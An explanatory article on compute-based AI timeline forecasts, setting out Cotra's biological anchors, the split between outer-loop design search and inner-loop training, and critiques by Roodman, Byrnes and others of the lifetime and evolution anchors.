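# Splitting compute between outer-loop search and inner-loop training in AI timeline estimates

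## Compute-based forecasts and the two loops of learning

Compute-based forecasting estimates when advanced AI will arrive by estimating how much computation ("compute") it takes to train such a system, then working out when a developer could pay for that much. The first step is harder because nobody has built such a system yet. Forecasters have therefore often used the human brain as a guide, since it is the one clear case of a general intelligence that already exists.

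That process had two nested parts. Evolution searched for brain designs over hundreds of millions of years, and each brain learned from experience within its lifetime. Likewise, in AI development, researchers search for good designs, and each training run fits one model. Counting only a lifetime of learning and counting all of evolution give estimates that differ by a factor of about ten trillion.

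These forecasts usually estimate when *transformative AI* will arrive, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the best-known forecast of this kind, described it in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times faster, so that it doubles in about two and a half years instead of twenty-five.

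### FLOP and training runs

The usual unit of computation is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Total computation is measured in FLOP, while a machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second, written FLOP/s. The totals are so large that forecasters compare them in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10^26 FLOP is three orders of magnitude, or a thousand times, more than 10^23 FLOP.

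Current AI models consist of adjustable numbers called parameters, which start out more or less random. In a training run, a program repeatedly shows the model examples, measures how far off its predictions are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI trained GPT-3, its 2020 language model, on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's forecast from the blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the compute for that run at about 10^23 FLOP. A machine working at 10^15 FLOP/s would have needed 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, which is why developers spread a run over many chips at once. According to the same essay, the compute behind leading models has since grown by about 3.6 times a year. At that rate, it grows roughly 600-fold in five years.

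### The two loops

The *outer loop* is the slow search over designs for a learner, including its architecture, learning rule and settings. The *inner loop* is the learning that one design does in one run. In biology, natural selection ran the outer loop by testing genomes, and the inner loop is the learning that turns a baby into a competent adult. In AI, the inner loop is a training run, and researchers run the outer loop, sometimes with the help of programs, by trying out architectures and keeping the ones that work.

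Some earlier forecasts left out the computation needed for the search. In the 1990s, Ray Kurzweil, Marvin Minsky and others asked when a computer as powerful as a human brain would become cheap, say $1,000 or $10,000, and predicted human-level AI at about that time. In the interview with Filan, Cotra objects that owning such a computer does not give anyone the program that would make it behave like a brain. Finding that program also takes computation.

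The difficulty is deciding how much compute to count for the outer-loop search. A forecaster who counts only the training run leaves out the search that made the run possible, including trial runs of designs that failed. But counting all of evolution would include a search that nobody intends to repeat, since researchers do not start with a few randomly connected nerve cells.

### Step one: how much compute

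Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at Open Philanthropy, divides the forecast into two questions: how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms and architectures of 2020, and in which year a project could afford that much. Cotra released the work as a draft and warned in the accompanying post, *Draft report on AI timelines*, that the specific numbers were still in flux.

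For the first question she used six *biological anchors*, quantities from biology that serve as guesses at the compute required. Two of them, the lifetime anchor and the evolution anchor, go straight to a total by adding up what nervous systems have computed. The other four build the total from parts:

training FLOP = F × H × (K × P^α)

F is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much as a person does in one second (three or four words, when reading). P is the number of parameters. The term in brackets is the number of data points needed to train that many parameters. Cotra took α to be around 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the data points.

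H is the *horizon length*: how much experience, in subjective seconds, it takes to tell whether a change to the model helped. A language model that guesses the next word finds out at once how good the guess was. A program playing StarCraft may have to finish a ten-minute game first, and a student working on a hard mathematics problem may spend an hour on it before looking up the answer. For an animal under natural selection the verdict comes after years, when it has or has not reproduced. Each of these counts as one data point. (The "time horizon" that the evaluator METR reports is something else, the length of task that a finished model can complete.)

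H has a very large effect because it multiplies everything else. Cotra considered values from one second to about 32 years, a span of nine orders of magnitude, and called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

In one example from the report, Cotra applied the formula to a model that could learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person can. She assumed a horizon of one hour, or 3,600 seconds, and a model between a bee and a mouse in size, with 3 billion parameters and 10^11 FLOP per subjective second. With K at 1,700, the model would need about 65 billion data points, and training it would take about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she considered optimistic for 2020, that would cost $200 million. She thought it unsurprising that nobody had spent this much on a model to play video games.

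Three of the six are *neural network anchors*, and they carry most of the weight. Cotra estimated that the brain performs about 10^15 FLOP/s and added one order of magnitude, on the grounds that human designs are often less efficient than natural ones. This gives a model that runs on 10^16 FLOP per subjective second. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, which suggested some 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The three anchors share these assumptions and differ only in horizon length:

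- Short: one second to about 17 minutes.
- Medium: 17 minutes to about 12 days.
- Long: 12 days to about 32 years.

Cotra's argument for long horizons starts from how slowly AI models learn. GPT-3 had gone through the equivalent of about 3,000 years of human reading, yet she judged it much less useful than a person in virtually every language-based job. She argued that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. The standard training procedure had shown no sign of becoming that efficient, so developers would probably have to train the model to be a good learner, which is called meta-learning. Evolution selected good learners over generations that lasted months or years, so the naive guess is that each data point in training would need to span about as much time. The long-horizon anchor in effect moves part of the outer loop into the inner one,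 because a single training run has to find a good learner, as natural selection did in biology.

The horizon could turn out shorter for several reasons. Developers can reward a model for steps that look promising, without waiting for the final result. They can also break a long task into short ones, and skills learned on short tasks may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota played strongly with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. However, a few data points with long horizons can raise the average a lot. If just 1% of the training data had a horizon of one year, the average over all the data would be at least three and a half days, which is well inside the medium band.

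The table lists all six anchors in order of compute. Each anchor's weight is Cotra's probability that it describes the least compute that would have been enough with 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What sets the figure | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain growing to adulthood, with an allowance for less efficient methods | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
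| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes; horizon of years | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-sized model, feedback within months or years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | All nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | | | 10% |

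Cotra gives the neural network anchors a combined weight of 65%. A widely used summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same total but swaps the weights of the short and long horizons. Its medians for those two horizons also differ from Cotra's by a factor of ten.

Cotra acknowledges that these weights are judgments. She treated the long-horizon anchor as a cautious default, with an 80% chance that that much compute or less would be enough, and gave the medium horizon the most weight because she expected some of the shortcuts to work. She gave the lifetime anchor little weight, partly because AI models have needed far more examples than people do to learn the same task. She told Filan that most of the criticism she received was about the weights, with some critics convinced that the lifetime anchor was right and others that nothing less than the evolution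 anchor would be enough. Giving every anchor equal weight left her median date much the same but considerably changed the probability of AI arriving within five or ten years.

### Step two: when a project can afford it

The second question depends on three trends. As Epoch AI summarises them, Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, levelling off after a fall of six orders of magnitude. She assumed that spending on a single training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The third trend is algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. She assumed this compute would halve roughly every two to three years; *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, a critique by the researcher Marius Hobbhahn, lists her range as 2 to 3.5 years.

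Forecasters often combine hardware and algorithms in one quantity called *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since some base year. If a developer has 3.6 times as much compute as a year ago, and new algorithms make each FLOP go three times as far, effective compute has grown nearly elevenfold. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) points out that such a multiplier has no meaning until someone chooses a measure of capability on which the old and new models count as equal. It also expresses growing doubt that a single number for training compute can determine what a model is able to do.

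The medium-horizon anchor can be converted into a date with rough arithmetic. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, 3 × 10^34 FLOP would have cost $3 × 10^17 in 2020. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), a plain-language account of the report, gives a similar figure of about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. Over thirty years the price of computation halves twelve times, and the compute required halves ten times if algorithmic progress halves it every three years. Together these reduce the cost by a factor of about four million, to some $70 billion. One per cent of American GDP was about $200 billion in 2020. On these assumptions, the training run becomes affordable shortly before 2050.

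Cotra's full calculation repeats this over the whole range of possible requirements, about 22 orders of magnitude, and counts the last row of the table as no transformative AI this century. It gave a probability of transformative AI of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median year was 2052, which she rounded to 2050.

Cotra had moved her median to 2040 by 2022, and Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that a forecast centred on the 2050s "no longer seems plausible", mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she assumed. In January 2026, Cotra wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that there was a 10% chance AI research would be almost fully automated by the end of that year.

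Other forecasters now give dates within a few years. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding is mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's is mid-2030. These dates are not directly comparable with 2050, because automated coding is a lower bar than transformative AI. Still, the group's medians for AI that at least matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about a year and a half earlier in that update. By mid-2026, its model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030, assuming only technical limits slow development. One of the forecasters thought this was overconfident and lowered it to 60%.

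## How search and training add up to a total

Cotra's formula covers one training run. The simplest way to add the search for a design is to count every design that researchers, or natural selection, had to try:

total compute = number of design trials × compute per trial

In biology, a trial is one animal's life, and the number of trials means little without their sizes. A human brain working at 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, performs 10^24 FLOP. (This is Cotra's raw figure, before the adjustments that raise the lifetime anchor to 10^28.) Her total for evolution is 10^41 FLOP, or 10^17 human lifetimes. But very few trials were nearly as large as a human lifetime. Cotra takes the typical ancestor to have been about as powerful as a nematode worm, at around 10^4 FLOP/s. Such a worm would need some 3,000 years to perform as much computation as a human brain does in one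 second.

### Trials of different sizes

AI developers also run most of their trials at a small scale. Let C be the compute of one full-length training run, and let f stand for the compute of a trial as a fraction of C. Then, for n trials followed by a final run:

total compute = C × (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) + C

Suppose a developer runs 100 trials that each use 1% of the full run's compute, then 3 trials that each use 10%, and then the full run. The small trials together use as much compute as one full run, and the larger ones use 0.3 as much. With the full run included, the total is 2.3 times the full run's compute.

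The *search multiplier* is this total divided by C. Here it is 2.3, and a developer who ran no experiments would have a multiplier of 1. If a human lifetime counts as the full-length run, the multiplier for evolution is about 10^17. On the logarithmic scale that forecasters use, a multiplier of 2.3 adds only about a third of an order of magnitude. To add a full order of magnitude, the developer's trials would have to use as much compute as nine full runs.

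The fractions refer to compute, which falls faster than model size. For a fixed horizon length, Cotra's formula makes total training compute grow with the number of parameters to the power 1.8. Running the model contributes 1 to that exponent, and the amount of data contributes 0.8. A model with a tenth of the parameters therefore needs about 1.6% of the compute of a full run, and one with a hundredth needs about 0.025%. A developer could train a hundred of the smaller models with 2.5% of the compute of a full run. Search therefore seems to need very little compute, provided that small trials predict what a large run will do.

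Cotra has no separate term for such trials. She asks what researchers could train after two to five years of trying, so most of their search appears in her forecast as time. Some of it also appears in her spending estimates. According to *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*, which compares her inputs with other forecasters' views, she estimated what companies would spend on a whole project, then divided that by the ratio of overall spending to spending on compute for the final training run. If a project costs $10 billion and the ratio is 5, $2 billion is left for the final run. This ratio resembles the search multiplier, although a project budget also covers costs such as salaries. A forecaster who multiplies the compute requirement by a search multiplier and also divides the budget by such a ratio counts the experiments twice.

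The total also omits the compute needed to run the environment in which the model learns. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, an online discussion, quotes Cotra saying that she adds no term for this. She expected an environment to need much less compute than the model itself, but a critic in the discussion still found her treatment of the issue unsatisfactory. The omission hardly matters for a model that learns from stored text, but it could matter a great deal for a developer who wanted to repeat evolution, because they would have to simulate the world that natural selection already had.

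### Roodman's two levels

The lifetime and evolution anchors are both special cases of the first formula. The total is the compute of one lifetime if there is one trial, and the compute of all of evolution if there are 10^17 lifetimes' worth of trials. Cotra instead treats the anchors separately, giving each of the six its own probability distribution and taking a weighted average.

The economist David Roodman objected to this averaging in *Comments on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* (2021), a review dating from April 2020. He argued that the anchors contradict one another even though, in principle, they all measure the same thing. The Bayesian way to combine several uncertain measurements of one quantity is to multiply their probability curves point by point and rescale the result so that it adds up to one. In his view, averaging the curves discards the information that they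 ought to agree.

Averaging two distributions and multiplying them can give very different answers. Suppose one bell curve for the required compute is centred on 10^28 FLOP and another on 10^41, each with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. Their average has a hump around each centre and gives about a 4% chance that the requirement lies between 10^33 and 10^36. Their product has a single hump centred between 10^34 and 10^35 and gives about a 52% chance of the same range. Roodman noted that, oddly, the combined estimate can land in a region that is unlikely under both curves. If one curve is narrower than the other, the product shifts towards the narrower one.

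Roodman cared more about getting forecasters to ask how the frameworks could be reconciled than about applying this rule mechanically. He proposed a single model with two levels of training, which match the inner and outer loops. The inner level trains *parameters*, and the outer level trains *hyperparameters*, the settings that a developer chooses before a run, such as the number of layers in the network. Each step of the outer level requires a whole inner run, which involves a huge number of small updates.

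Several readers of the review rejected the argument about averaging because the anchors are rival hypotheses about how the first transformative AI will come about. The short-horizon and long-horizon anchors, for instance, cannot both be true, so multiplying their probabilities has no clear meaning. One reader compared Cotra's method to Bayesian model averaging, a standard way of handling uncertainty about which model is true.

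The critics are right on this point. If two scales weigh the same parcel and read 4 kg and 6 kg, 5 kg is a sensible estimate. But if a customer has ordered one parcel of each weight and does not know which has arrived, 5 kg is almost certainly wrong. The anchors are more like the two parcels. Cotra's weights concern the *least* compute that would have been enough, so only one anchor can be correct. The anchors also share inputs. For example, four of them use the same estimate of how fast a transformative model would run, and multiplying their curves would count that estimate four times as if it were independent evidence.

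Roodman's two-level model, the more useful part of the review, does not depend on his rule for combining curves. None of Cotra's anchors covers the case in which researchers need, say, a thousand brain-lifetimes of training to find a good design. Her curves do cover that range, because she gave the lifetime anchor a long tail towards higher compute and the evolution anchor a long tail towards lower compute. The tails express doubt about the anchors without showing what would put the answer at one point or another. In a two-level model, the forecaster has to state how many full-length runs the search needs, and can look for evidence about that number. A forecaster who cannot tell whether it is ten or ten billion still has to average over the possibilities, but they are possible values of one quantity that people can study.

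### Byrnes's two mappings

The number of runs depends on what counts as a run, which can reasonably be defined in more than one way. The essay *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* describes companies, living bodies and AI as having "two (or more)" levels, in which a slow outer test such as bankruptcy or death shapes a faster inner learner. The outer test is slow because it gives so little information. An owner who learned only whether the company had gone bankrupt would have to judge millions or billions of decisions from a single yes or no. In a system with three or four levels, the forecaster has to choose which boundary separates search from training.

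One possible way to separate the outer loop from the inner loop is by whether the learner starts again. Daniel Grimmer's *Evolutionary Meta-Learning in Neural Networks as a Neutral Testing Ground* (2026), a philosophy paper on using neural networks to model human cognition, places the boundary at a reset, after which the next run begins with a changed starting point or learning rule.

Steven Byrnes, who researches brain-like AI, had argued for much the same line in comments on Cotra's draft in 2020. He thought that the genome anchor in particular drew it in the wrong place, and he set out two ways of matching the brain to machine learning:

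| In biology | Byrnes's own mapping | The mapping he attributes to the report |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime of about a billion seconds | One whole training run | One episode within training, such as one play of a video game |
| The genome | Hyperparameters | The model's weights, meaning its learned parameters |
| The synapses of an adult | The weights of the trained model | Perhaps the model's internal activity during an episode |
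| Many lifetimes | Many training runs | One training run |

Byrnes argues that a human lifetime corresponds to a full training run, because that is when almost all the information enters. The genome sets up the brain with a fairly small number of adjustable quantities, and a long period of learning then sets a very large number of synapses. Adults acquire almost everything they know during that period. Similarly, a machine learning model acquires almost all its information during training, while its few hyperparameters are set outside it. He therefore sees little sense in comparing a lifetime with one play of a video game, in which a model learns next to nothing.

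His description fits parts of the report. Cotra imagines a long-horizon training run in which copies of a model compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, in episodes that each last several subjective years. Thousands of years of experience would be a small part of one run. The genome anchor combines such episodes with a genome-sized set of parameters, on the grounds that evolution searched over compact genomes rather than over all possible brains. But his description does not fit the short-horizon anchor, where nothing in training resembles a lifetime.

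The count depends heavily on the choice of mapping. In the genome anchor, a typical episode lasts about five years and takes about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, so Cotra's median of 3 × 10^33 FLOP covers roughly two billion episodes. Byrnes guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full-length runs. He said the guess was "not based on anything in particular" and that a better one could come from looking at how much developers need to adjust hyperparameters in practice. He believed OpenAI had trained the largest version of GPT-3 only once, after finding good settings in smaller studies.

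In his 2021 post *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, he lowered the number to "as few as 1 or 2" full-length runs, plus many smaller studies. He added that developers may be able to salvage a partly trained model from a flawed run. In the accounting formula, such a run adds only the part they have to repeat. Two full runs and the small trials from the earlier example would give a search multiplier of 3.3, compared with 10 to 100 for his original guess.

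Another commenter roughly estimated how the original guess of 10 to 100 runs would change the forecast. That many runs add one or two orders of magnitude to the lifetime anchor. Reading Cotra's charts by eye and keeping her other assumptions, the commenter got about a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2035, fifteen years before Cotra's median. Astral Codex Ten reports that effective compute has since grown faster than Cotra assumed, so the same exercise would now give an earlier year.

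The commenter started from Cotra's version of the lifetime anchor, which includes a large allowance for inefficient methods. Byrnes rejects that allowance. Without it, 10 to 100 lifetimes come to between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Growth of 3.6 times a year from GPT-3's 10^23 FLOP gives about 2 × 10^26 by 2026, so a single leading training run has probably passed that range already. This is consistent with Byrnes's argument. *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* assumes, for the sake of argument, that human intelligence rests on a learning algorithm very different from those of today's neural networks, and that nobody yet knows how it works. On that assumption, developers could have all the compute they need and still lack the design. The compute total would then be a poor guide to the date, which would depend mainly on when somebody discovers the algorithm.

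### When the training run is itself a search

The table's entry for an adult's synapses under the second mapping is tentative. Byrnes wondered whether Cotra meant a network whose weights represented the genome and whose internal activity represented the synapses, but he doubted that this would work. A human brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, while the genome holds about 7.5 × 10^8 bytes, so the brain has far more room for what it learns than the genome has for instructions. Ordinary neural networks, by contrast, usually have more weights than units of internal activity.

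Yet language models do learn in something like this way. When its prompt contained a few worked examples of a task, GPT-3 could often do the next one without any change to its weights. This is called *in-context learning*. It lasts only while the examples remain in the text the model is processing, so it doesn't carry over to a new conversation.

From this point of view, training is the outer loop. GPT-3's training text divides into 150 million stretches of about 2,000 tokens, each a short "lifetime" equal to about eleven minutes of human reading. Training adjusted the weights after each batch of lifetimes and kept whatever made the model better at using the text so far to predict what came next. In Cotra's terms this is meta-learning, and in July 2020 she thought GPT-3 had not got very far with it. Most of the tasks it picked up were ones a person could do in under a minute from the description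 alone. Her assessment no longer fits later models, so the case matters more now than when she wrote.

A training run also resembles evolution in the amount of language involved. Grimmer estimates that a line of parents and children hearing 20,000 words a day for 100,000 years would have heard about 730 billion words. GPT-3's training text was of the same order of magnitude, and current models often train on trillions of tokens. A benchmark for training models on as much language as a child hears allows only 100 million words. Grimmer still counts the training run as an inner loop and calls the match in scale a coincidence. The match is weak evidence in any case, because each generation biologically inherited a slightly different genome, not the words its ancestors had heard.

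There is a better reason to think that a training run does some of what evolution did. Cotra points out that babies may be born with a grasp of how objects behave, what faces look like and how languages are structured. A neural network with random weights has none of this and must learn it during the run, unless researchers find a way to build it in. One reader of Byrnes's work went further, suggesting that evolution corresponds to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of general data, and that a person's lifetime corresponds to the shorter fine-tuning that follows. The boundary between the outer and inner loops would then fall within what a developer would call one training run.

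How much of a run counts as outer-loop search and how much as inner-loop training depends on the mix of horizon lengths in its data. Cotra considered a model in which a share q of the data has the shortest horizon, a share q of what remains has the next shortest, and so on, from one second up to a billion seconds. The average horizon is fifteen minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. At the lower value, nearly all the compute goes to episodes that last years, and the run looks much more like selection among learners than like one learner growing up.

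Total compute is the same wherever we draw the line between search and training. In the earlier example, the developer used the equivalent of 1.3 full runs for trials and 1 for the final run, or 2.3 in total. If each fresh start from random weights begins a new trial, 1.3 runs' worth of compute was search and 1 was training. If each prompt instead counts as a lifetime, all 2.3 runs were search, and the inner loop is only the small amount of compute the model uses to read one prompt.

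The biological comparison does change, from 10^24 FLOP if the training run is treated as a lifetime to 10^41 if it is treated as evolution. In-context learning weakens Byrnes's claim that a lifetime must match a whole training run, since it lets models learn within a single episode. However, it does not show that the larger figure is correct, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, works very differently from natural selection. Gradient descent calculates which direction each weight should move, whereas selection depends only on which animals leave offspring.

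The search multiplier draws the line between search and training at the start of each new full-length run, which is the practical place for it when counting what developers spend. However, the long-horizon anchor already includes part of the search, so a forecaster who multiplied it by the number of generations in evolution would count that part twice.

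## Counting all of evolution or a single lifetime

The evolution and lifetime anchors each multiply a speed of computation by a length of time, without using horizon lengths or parameter counts. People disagree about what this calculation leaves out and how much to adjust the result.

### Evolution: 10^41 FLOP

Cotra starts the clock with the first nervous systems. Virtually all animals have neurons of some kind, so she dates the first ones to about the time when animals split off from other complex life, roughly 600 million years ago. She rounds the time since then to 10^16 seconds. (It is closer to 2 × 10^16, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) For the population she uses nematode worms, of which somewhere between 10^20 and 10^22 are alive at any moment:

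10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

She chose worms because very small animals do so much of the world's neural computation. Seven billion people, at 10^15 FLOP/s each, perform about 7 × 10^24 FLOP every second, slightly less than the 10^25 that nematodes perform. But people have been numerous only recently, while worms have probably been about as common as they are now for most of the period. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had lived to 32, their brains would have performed 10^35 FLOP, a millionth of the total. The evolution anchor therefore consists largely of computation by worms, so a forecaster who thinks worms contributed little to the evolution of the human brain has a reason to lower it.

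Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, had earlier counted neurons instead. They gave each of the world's 10^19 insects as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, and multiplied the total by ten to include all other animals, giving 10^25 neurons alive at a time. Simulating one neuron takes a few FLOP/s in a crude model and around 10^10 FLOP/s in a very detailed one. They concluded that a computer would need between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOP/s to replay a billion years of evolution in one year. (The inputs they list put the low end nearer 10^34.) A year at those speeds comes to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 FLOP, so Cotra's figure is towards the bottom of their range. Most of the spread comes from not knowing how much detail a simulated neuron needs.

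### Why forecasters treat it as an upper bound

Before Cotra's report, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers both argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers can probably produce it too. Cotra's anchor adds a compute estimate to this argument. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the estimate as a "soft upper bound" because developers should not need more compute than natural selection used if their designs and training methods are at least as efficient. The bound is soft because those methods might be less efficient. Cotra disagreed with researchers who would expect a higher requirement, but she still thought this anchor should give that possibility substantial weight.

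The bound has mattered most in arguments about this century as a whole. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky puts the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at about two in three, partly because, on Cotra's projections, a developer could by then afford as many computations as all animals in history have performed. Cotra caps how far the price of computation can fall, so a dollar would never buy more than about 10^23 FLOP, and even a trillion-dollar run would come to 10^35. The remaining factor of a million has to come from better algorithms that get the same result with less computation.

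There are good reasons to expect that an engineered search would need much less compute than evolution did. Natural selection was not directed at intelligence, and greater intelligence often required more food or a slower childhood. Shulman and Bostrom add that in very dangerous surroundings an animal may die before it benefits from learning. Much of natural selection also acted on things an engineer can ignore, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations kept recurring. Cotra points out that the size of a population depends on how many animals a habitat can feed, not on how many a good search would need. An engineer could also test directly for the desired abilities, whereas in nature a clever animal might still die by bad luck.

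The savings are much harder to quantify. Shulman and Bostrom wrote that, for all anyone knew, they could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Reducing Cotra's total by 25 orders of magnitude would leave 10^16 FLOP, about ten seconds of activity in one human brain, so the largest figure cannot apply to that total. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the savings would be enough to make rerunning evolution practical. Few people defend the evolution anchor as a forecast of how somebody will build transformative AI, and its value depends on whether it really is an upper bound on the compute needed.

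### Simulating the world as well as the brains

Cotra's total covers only nervous systems. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that neurons respond to what an animal sees and touches, so rerunning evolution would also require computing the animal's surroundings. A program that learns Go by playing, for example, needs a board as well as a network. Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate the computation needed for the environment but found it difficult, because nobody knows how simple a world could be and still produce intelligence. They collected other people's estimates and added their own. The table lists these estimates and one further calculation, for simulating a separate game world for each worm.

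| What the estimate covers | How the figure arises | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Nervous systems only | Cotra's count | 10^41 |
| One world like that of the video game Minecraft | A home computer running for a billion years | adds 5 × 10^27 |
| One simulated atmosphere | A weather supercomputer running for a billion years | adds 4 × 10^29 |
| A Minecraft-like world for every worm | 10^21 home computers running for a billion years | 5 × 10^48 |
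| Every atom in living things and their surroundings | One FLOP per atom per second | 10^60 |

The small figures for one game world and one atmosphere are not very reassuring, because a Minecraft world has far fewer than 10^21 animals and a weather model is far too coarse to represent an animal as small as a worm. The last row comes from the blogger Meandering Moose, who argued that evolution acts on molecules and that a true upper bound should include them. Ahuja and Schmidt note that one FLOP per atom is almost certainly too low, since atoms affect one another.

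It is more useful to ask how much compute the environment could use without changing the answer much. If it uses as much as all the brains together, 10^25 FLOP/s, the total doubles, which is negligible on this scale. Spread over the Earth's surface, that budget gives 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s per square metre, or one computer able to run Minecraft for every plot of five metres by five. This seems generous for large animals, but divided among the worms it gives each one only 10^4 FLOP/s for everything it meets, as much as its own nervous system uses. Whether the environment adds much to the total therefore depends on whether the worms need detailed surroundings, and it may be possible to leave most of the worms out.

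Cotra added no term for the environment, reasoning from video games. As she understood it, programs that play them used roughly as much compute as the game engines, and larger models could still get better at the same games. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that a close copy of nature would be the best place to evolve intelligence. A world designed to reward abstract reasoning could need much less compute. They also considered letting robots learn in the real world, which needs no simulation, but robots move in real time and might take millions of years to repeat the important steps in evolution.

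These replies are reasonable, but they weaken the claim that the evolution estimate is an upper bound. That claim was persuasive because evolution actually produced intelligence, and nobody has seen that happen in a much simpler world than the Earth. The compute needed for training and for simulation may also fall at different rates, since a better training method reduces the compute needed to train a model but not the compute needed to simulate physics.

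Another approach starts from the energy available. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy any computer must use to erase one bit of information, so a fixed supply of energy limits how much computation is possible. According to Ahuja and Schmidt, the forecaster Ege Erdil applied this limit to the 4 × 10^24 joules in the Earth's yearly energy budget, then reduced the result by about eleven orders of magnitude, mainly because real systems are far from the limit and most of the energy plays no part in evolution. This left about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the rate at which a human brain or a whole human body turns energy into computation. The brain's rate gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP, and the body's gave 2 × 10^40, which they preferred.

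Both results are close to Cotra's 10^41, which gives some support to her count of neural computation. But this doesn't resolve Sempere's objection. As Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, simulating a physical process can take more energy than the process itself, so the Earth's energy budget doesn't limit the energy needed to simulate the Earth.

### A search that may have been lucky

Even a perfect count of what evolution computed on Earth might be far below the compute needed to evolve intelligence again. Shulman and Bostrom compare a case where intelligence evolves on most planets with life to one where it takes so much luck that it evolves on only one planet in 10^1000. In both cases, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where intelligence evolved, so they would see the same evidence. This is called an *observation selection effect*. If intelligence is very rare, a developer would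 have to simulate a huge number of planets to get one success.

How far our own existence counts as evidence depends on an unsettled question in probability. Under the *self-indication assumption*, a person should favour theories on which more observers exist. Far more observers exist if intelligence evolves easily than if it doesn't, so this assumption makes it almost impossible to believe that evolving intelligence is hard, whatever biologists find. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to learning so much about biology from so little. Under the main alternative, the *self-sampling assumption*, people should reason as if they were a random member of some group of actual observers, such as all intelligent beings. All of these evolved somewhere, so the fact that humans did is no evidence of how difficult it was, and the difficulty has to be judged from other facts about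 the history of life.

One such fact is that complex learning arose more than once. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses have large nervous systems and use tools. Crows and elephants also evolved intelligence separately. The selection effect applies only to the steps that led to us, so these other cases suggest that getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly intelligent animal is not extremely hard. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to evolve neurons or human-level intelligence, because all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor and no other living species has reached the human level. Shulman and Bostrom write that, as far as anyone knows, nervous systems evolved only once.

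The timing of human evolution is further evidence of how many very unlikely steps it required. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who have an hour to pick five locks, some of which would normally take ten or a hundred hours. Nearly everyone fails. Among the few who succeed, the hard locks all take about the same time, and about that much time is left at the end. The same pattern should roughly hold for planets that must complete several very unlikely steps before their star makes them uninhabitable. The Earth probably had a little over a billion years left when humans appeared, about a fifth of its habitable life. With seven hard steps, only 0.8^7, or 21%, of successful planets would have finished this early. Shulman and Bostrom take this as evidence against a large number of hard steps, and they think at most one can have occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

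A few hard steps can still make success very rare. In the median case of a later model by Hanson, there are about six hard steps, and only one planet in 10^20 gives rise to a civilisation that spreads through space. Simulating 10^20 planets would raise the evolution anchor to 10^61 FLOP. One longer search would need far less compute than many short parallel ones, because the chance of completing six hard steps grows with roughly the sixth power of the time available. A search that runs 2,000 times longer is about 10^20 times more likely to succeed, so it adds a little over three orders of magnitude to the anchor instead of twenty. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil used Hanson's model and a similar argument about long and parallel searches to put the correction at no more than six orders of magnitude.

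Erdil also saw a case for making no correction. If the abilities that matter for general intelligence all appeared in the last ten million years, and hard steps are typically about 300 million years apart, then probably no hard step falls in the part of evolution that developers need to repeat. This assumes that early nervous systems matter little, or are at least easy to replace with artificial ones. Artificial neural networks are some evidence for this assumption, although Shulman and Bostrom caution that even good models of a neuron might miss something subtle.

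### Lin's objection: a search needs a space

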